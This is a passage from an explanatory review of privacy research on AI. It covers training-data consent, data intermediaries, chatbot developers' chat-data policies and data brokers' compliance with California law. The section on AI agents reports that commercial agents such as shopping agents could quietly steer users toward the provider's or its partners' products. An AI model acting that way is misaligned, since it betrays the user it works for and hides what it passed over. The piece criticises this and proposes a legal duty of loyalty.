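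Compliance with the signal is a serious problem. Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored it 86 percent of the time. Even if every site obeyed the signal, people would still have to switch it on, so California is adopting the mechanism King wanted, but as an opt-out rather than the opt-in she wanted. The signal also doesn't stop a company from scraping data or training on data it collected itself.

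### Would opt-in slow AI down?

King and Meinhardt expect critics to say their measures would stall AI. They reply that the measures won't cripple the industry but might slow some progress, which "may be a feature, not a bug," given widespread worries about safety. That reply will mainly persuade people who already think AI is moving too fast.

They also argue that developers may need less data than they think, but their examples are weak. Small models trained on TinyStories, a small set of artificial children's stories, learned to write coherent English, but people expect much more of a chatbot. Berkeley researchers trained the chatbot Koala on carefully chosen data, but they built it on a Meta model that had already learned from a huge amount of scraped text.

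Opt-in could also help the largest companies, because they already hold so much data and newcomers would have to ask for theirs. King and Meinhardt recognize this and want public investment in ethically sourced datasets that smaller developers could use.

### Tracing the training data

Opt-in rules come too late for data already online, so King and Meinhardt want regulators to oversee the whole "data supply chain," from collection through training to deletion. Developers would have to record where each dataset came from and whether the people in it consented. They would also have to show that training matched what people had agreed to, and a vague statement about improving "products and services" wouldn't be enough. Regulators could then check compliance with purpose limitation without waiting for a data subject to complain.

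King admits that methods for documenting datasets are immature, and she suggests testing them in supervised trials before lawmakers require any particular one. She also doesn't know when such records would show that a company shouldn't build a system at all.

When they wrote, neither the EU nor the United States generally required developers to disclose where their training data came from. Both the EU and California now require something:

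- The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, and it sent providers its first formal questions three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
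- California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. King and Saade found the results short, vague and "hardly actionable," and they blame the lack of specific enforcement provisions.

Even a detailed summary of training data lists sources, not people, so a person still couldn't tell whether her data was in the training set. Disclosure is more useful to regulators and researchers, who can compare it with what a company promised.

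Besides disclosure, King and Saade would require developers to remove certain kinds of personal data from scraped material, even where privacy statutes exempt the data because it was public. They also want companies to get opt-in consent before training on chats and to block models from revealing personal information. A developer can filter out Social Security numbers fairly easily, but a filter for anything related to mental health would either miss a lot or block too much. Another drawback of blocking is that the developer has to keep a record of the information it wants to suppress.

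### Data intermediaries

King and Meinhardt's most ambitious proposal is to have data intermediaries deal with companies on people's behalf. A member might allow her data to be used for medical research but not for advertising, and software would apply her choice to each request. An intermediary with a million members could also bargain over terms, which no single customer can do. This addresses the imbalance of power that King studied in her dissertation. King and Meinhardt prefer licensing data to selling it, because someone who sells her data gets paid once and may lose control of it permanently.

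Some of the tools people would need to control their data already exist or are being developed. Consumer Reports runs an app called Permission Slip that sends companies requests to delete a person's data or stop selling it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, is developing Solid, a standard for keeping personal data in "pods" that its owner controls. But progress could be slow. The GDPR has given Europeans a right to move their data between services since 2018, yet it's still hard to take a social media history to a competitor, partly because conversations involve several people.

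An organization that holds data on millions of people could easily become another data broker. King and Meinhardt raise this danger and would impose strict regulation and a legal duty to act in members' interests. An intermediary also has little bargaining power if a developer can scrape similar information for free, so the proposal depends on rules that make companies ask first.

### Whom does an AI agent work for?

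Companies now offer a different kind of software that acts for people, the AI agent. It runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot but carries out tasks, such as comparing hotels and booking one with a stored credit card. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that companies build these agents for their own commercial purposes. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, for example, buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has an incentive to record those purchases and to steer people toward its advertisers, and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

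Disclosing the conflict of interest wouldn't be enough, because a user doesn't see the options her agent passed over. Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and King therefore propose a duty of loyalty, which would require companies to put the user's interests first, as lawyers must for their clients. The duty would bind the companies that develop and deploy an agent, because the software itself has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages. Courts probably wouldn't impose the duty under existing agency law, so it would need new legislation or regulation.

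The duty would include at least four obligations:

1. Companies disclose business relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
2. They don't steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user's interests. An agent couldn't quietly book a partner's hotel when a cheaper one had better reviews.
3. They use data from the task only to carry it out, unless the user gives informed consent to something else, such as advertising or training.
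4. They get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The proposal is deliberately narrow and covers an agent only while it acts with authority a user has delegated. It would start in health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

King's position seems to have shifted. In 2024 she and Meinhardt thought independent intermediaries might serve people better than technology platforms under a similar duty, because a platform's interests would always be in tension with its customers'. The 2026 proposal puts the duty on companies with that same conflict. King may have accepted this because commercial agents reached consumers before independent intermediaries did. The exception for informed consent is harder to defend. If a company can use data for advertising or training once the user clicks "agree," the duty of loyalty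 will rely on the kind of consent King has long criticized, unless regulators control how companies ask.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A user who overpays by $30 for a hotel probably won't notice, and wouldn't sue if she did. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC. They also want agents to carry digital credentials, because an agent now often logs in with its user's password, so a bank can't tell the two apart or see what the user authorized.

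In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner put forward a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require companies to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. It would also direct the federal standards agency to develop credentials, but registered companies wouldn't have to use them. The brief recommends that Congress make using them a condition of registration.

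## What did King's studies find about chatbot developers and data brokers?

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined what six US developers tell users about how they handle chat data, which is what users type, say or upload to a chatbot, together with its replies. Developers can use this data for training without having to scrape or buy it, because users supply it. It can be very revealing. A medical form might show that someone has HIV, while a conversation might also show that he got it from injecting drugs.

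The six companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together had nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market by some estimates. King, Kevin Klyman and three other Stanford researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to see which documents a new user would come across. This gave them 28 documents, as they stood in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand using a scheme drawn mainly from the CCPA, with extra categories for AI training, and a second researcher reviewed each person's coding.

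Even researchers had difficulty finding the terms. OpenAI's were spread across at least six documents, four of them help pages. Someone who read only a company's main privacy policy would usually have missed something important, although the CCPA requires that policy to be comprehensive.

### What the companies told users

King and colleagues conclude that all six developers train on users' chats by default. Their summary table is more cautious:

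| | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers an opt-out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows accounts at ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The finding on training is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, where Amazon told users it might review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models." Training is therefore likely, but it would be safer to count five clear cases and one probable case than six clear ones.

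The researchers write that neither Google nor Meta offered a clear way to opt out, but their table lists one for Google. They also write that every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, although the table lists only three that do. Both statements about retention could be true if the table covers ordinary chats and the text includes the exceptions, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

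The companies' policies on teenagers varied. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, though it didn't check ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but didn't train on their chats, and Google trained on them only if the teenager opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't explain their approach. King and colleagues inferred that these three treat teenagers like adults, and so counted four companies that appear to train on children's chats. The inference is reasonable for Meta and OpenAI but doubtful for Amazon, which according to the table doesn't allow teenage accounts.

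The researchers' findings on uploaded files are also inconsistent. They write that Amazon, Google and OpenAI may train on these files and that Microsoft doesn't. In a second table, they list Google and Meta as training on them and Microsoft as not doing so, but mark Amazon and OpenAI "Not Specified."

Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may read chats to help improve models, and both warned users about what they typed. Separating a chat from the user's account doesn't necessarily make it anonymous, because the words in it can identify someone. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The reporters identified at least one user from what the contractors shared. Only Microsoft said it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

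Business customers got better terms than consumers. Developers generally didn't train on a business's chats unless it agreed. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. It's good evidence that a developer can run a chatbot without training on every customer's conversations, but it doesn't show that developers could also manage without consumers' chats.

These findings all describe what companies tell users, which may differ from what they do. Lawyers often write policies broadly to keep options open, and King and colleagues treat "may" as a yes unless the company rules the practice out. That's a fair way to judge what users are agreeing to, but it might overstate how much chat data companies use to train models. Outsiders can't check, because developers don't let them inspect the training data.

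### "Improve the model for everyone"

Beneath the switch that controls training on chats, OpenAI tells users that training on their content "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it." King and colleagues argue that this wording works through guilt, since a person who turns the switch off seems to be refusing to help other people. They class it as a dark pattern called guilt-shaming, similar to a button that reads "No thanks, I prefer paying full price." The wording also presents the company's interest as the public's and omits any risk to the user.

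OpenAI's claim is probably true, so the wording isn't deceptive in the ordinary sense, and it's much milder than a button worded to mock the shopper. Still, there is some reason to think such appeals work, because most of the 23andMe customers King interviewed were partly motivated by the belief that they were helping medical research.

However, the study did not measure the effect of OpenAI's wording. The kind of test King wants regulators to run could compare that wording with a plainer label, such as "Train on my chats." The default may well matter more than the label, because users see the label only if they look for it.

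### Anthropic drops opt-in

When King and her colleagues collected the policies, Anthropic was the only one of the six developers that required users' explicit agreement before training on their chats. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would start training on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and the researchers updated their findings before publication.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by October 8 (originally September 28) to keep using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. But the market research firm eMarketer reported that Anthropic had set training to "on," and *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goldfarb, warned that users had to opt out actively. Anyone who accepted the new terms without changing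 that setting had agreed to training.

Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. The change covered only new or resumed chats and didn't apply to business customers. Anthropic said it would filter or obscure sensitive data and wouldn't use deleted chats in future training.

This was better than a switch buried in a settings menu, because every existing user at least saw the question. It still fell short of opt-in as King uses the term, because a hurried click counted as consent. The change also ended the best example of a leading developer asking users first.

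King and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Congress should pass a comprehensive privacy law.
2. Developers should need opt-in consent to train on chats.
3. They should explain their AI practices in their privacy policies and in standard, readable documents.
4. They should filter personal information out of chats by default.
5. They should adopt more private designs, such as temporary chats or models that run on the user's own computer.

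### What has changed since

Several of the companies have revised their terms since May 2025:

- **OpenAI** still trains by default on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning the switch off doesn't cover everything. If a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. It may also train on sessions in a special program for sensitive cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company adds that it takes steps to reduce personal information in training data, and that parents may manage the training setting on linked teen accounts. It keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them.
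- **Google** now describes a clear opt-out. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity, and Google then stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. With the setting on, Google deletes chats after 18 months by default. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.
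- **Anthropic** still lets users decide about training. In Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it said in July 2026 that Claude remained free of ads and that it might ask users to confirm their age or identity.
- **Meta** has found another use for chats. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's interactions with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using Meta AI.

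Meta's change is a good example of why King objects to weak purpose limitation. Someone who asks a chatbot which stroller to buy wants an answer, and the company reuses the question to sell advertising.

### What King asked of Congress

King took her findings to a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on November 18, 2025. In her written testimony, King (2025), in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, concentrated on health. Federal law protects what a patient tells a doctor, but generally not what the same person tells a general-purpose chatbot. King argued that developers design chatbots to keep people talking, and that people disclose more as a result. She asked Congress for three things:

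1. Baseline design rules for privacy and safety, which might include limits on how long and how often people chat.
2. Less personal data in training. Developers would disclose their sources, stop enrolling users by default, and remove personal information from chats. By default they would also leave out whole conversations about sensitive subjects such as health.
3. Public reporting on privacy, safety and users' own experiences of harm, with access to chatbot training data for vetted researchers.

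One of King's main reasons for limiting training on chats is that language models can memorize text and repeat it word for word. As she acknowledged, researchers had shown this for text scraped from the internet, so the risk to chats was an extrapolation. It is a plausible one, and a leak of chats would have worse consequences. But excluding every conversation about health could make chatbots worse at answering health questions, a drawback she didn't address.

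King also told the subcommittee to expect developers to consider putting ads in chats and making money from what users disclose. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT soon afterward, in February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to personalize ads for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if that changes.

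King cited a CCPA rule in California as an imperfect model for the reporting requirement. The rule makes companies publish how many privacy requests they receive and fulfill. By then, she and her colleagues had spent months checking whether data brokers complied with a similar requirement, and they found that most did not.

### The Delete Act

Californians have rights over the data that brokers hold, but to use them a person has to know which brokers to ask. California's Delete Act of 2023 makes this easier. Brokers must do the following:

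- Register each year with CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, and pay a fee.
- Publish by July 1 how many requests of each type they received in the previous calendar year, how many they granted and denied, and how long they took.
- Provide a web page for making requests, without dark patterns.
- Act on requests that come through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), a state website where a resident can send one request to every registered broker. This duty began in August 2026, and brokers must process requests every 45 days.
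- Undergo an independent audit every three years, starting in 2028.

DROP also expands the right to delete. Under the CCPA, people can make a business delete only the data it collected from them directly, which leaves out much of what brokers hold. Through DROP, they can also make brokers delete data from other sources and inferences about them, with some exemptions.

### How brokers treated requests

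*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) tested how brokers were complying before DROP opened. King, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Apoorva Panidapu and Daniel Ho then summarized the work for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026).

The researchers first checked the websites of all 522 brokers on the 2025 registry for the figures each had to publish, once in June and again 45 days after the July 1 deadline. Only 9 percent had published all of them, and 45 percent had published none. Even for the most common requests, to delete data or stop its sale, only 53 percent gave a number.

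They then examined the request process at 250 brokers. They picked 50 at random from the 238 that had published no figures. They sorted the other 284 into four equal groups by number of requests and picked 50 from each, then weighted the results to represent all 522. They found the following:

- 43 percent offered no way to exercise at least one of the six rights in the CCPA.
- 37 percent demanded proof of identity for requests where California law forbids it.
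- 43 percent made people submit several forms asking for the same information.
- 21 percent required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. One broker required eight in a row.
- 10 percent had a broken link or a contact address that didn't work.

The 9 percent figure measures only whether brokers published their figures, though news coverage has made it sound broader. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) describes it as the share of brokers "fully complying with the law." A broker that promptly deleted everyone's data but didn't publish its figures would be left out of the 9 percent. The results from the 250 request processes matter more to a person trying to get her data deleted.

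The researchers mostly inspected these processes and didn't test whether brokers honored requests. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by asking all 543 brokers then on the registry for the data each held. Over 40 percent never replied. Their paper also contradicts the claim by King and her co-authors in the Stanford brief that no other researchers had studied brokers' compliance with these laws.

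Brokers that published figures reported fulfilling 73 percent of requests to know what data they held and more than 80 percent of other requests. These rates are better than what van Kempen and colleagues found, but they don't contradict that study, because brokers that publish figures are probably more diligent than the rest. The figures are also unreliable. When Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 457 brokers' websites with what the same brokers later told the state about the same year, only 27 matched exactly.

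The study covered only registered brokers, so compliance may be worse among unregistered ones. Of the brokers that received fewer requests, 55 percent left out some rights, compared with 18 percent of those that received more. Bad forms may put people off, or smaller brokers may get less attention and also spend less on their websites, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

### Why brokers ignore the rules

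Gueorguieva and colleagues think the penalties explain part of the problem. A broker can be fined $200 a day for failing to register or for deleting data late, but there is no fine for failing to publish request figures. Consumers generally can't sue. Legislators dropped a broad right to sue in 2018, when they negotiated the CCPA with the technology industry to keep a stricter measure off the ballot. CalPrivacy therefore has to do most of the enforcement with limited staff and money.

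The researchers recommend fines for missing figures and for dark patterns in request forms, and a right for consumers to sue brokers individually or as a group. They want brokers to report in one machine-readable format and to count Californians separately. In the brief, they also urge other states to set up registries, which only four states have so far.

Group lawsuits would fit this kind of harm because one person rarely loses enough to justify suing a broker alone. But a law allowing them would be hard to get through Congress, where disagreement over the right to sue has helped block federal privacy bills since 2022.

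The researchers also want the state to write standard templates for request forms. King's 2021 proposal instead let companies design their own interfaces and had regulators judge them by their effects. The broker study supports this change because testing hundreds of brokers' forms would be expensive, while the state could test one template and require every broker to use it.

DROP goes further by letting people request deletion and opt out without using the brokers' forms. By August 2026, more than half a million of California's roughly 39 million residents had signed up. King told Stanford HAI that DROP's success depends on publicity, which is a weakness of any opt-out system. It also depends on brokers actually deleting the data, and the first audits are more than a year away.

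### Do AI developers buy from brokers?

A 2025 amendment to the Delete Act requires data brokers to disclose whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI, and 32 brokers on the 2026 registry said they had. King and her co-authors argue that privacy protections for brokered data therefore need to extend to AI development.

The number is small compared with the more than 500 registered brokers, and it doesn't show how much data they sold, which developers bought it, or whether anyone trained a model on it. Developers don't have to disclose these details. If any did train on brokered data, deleting a broker's record through DROP wouldn't change the models they had already trained.
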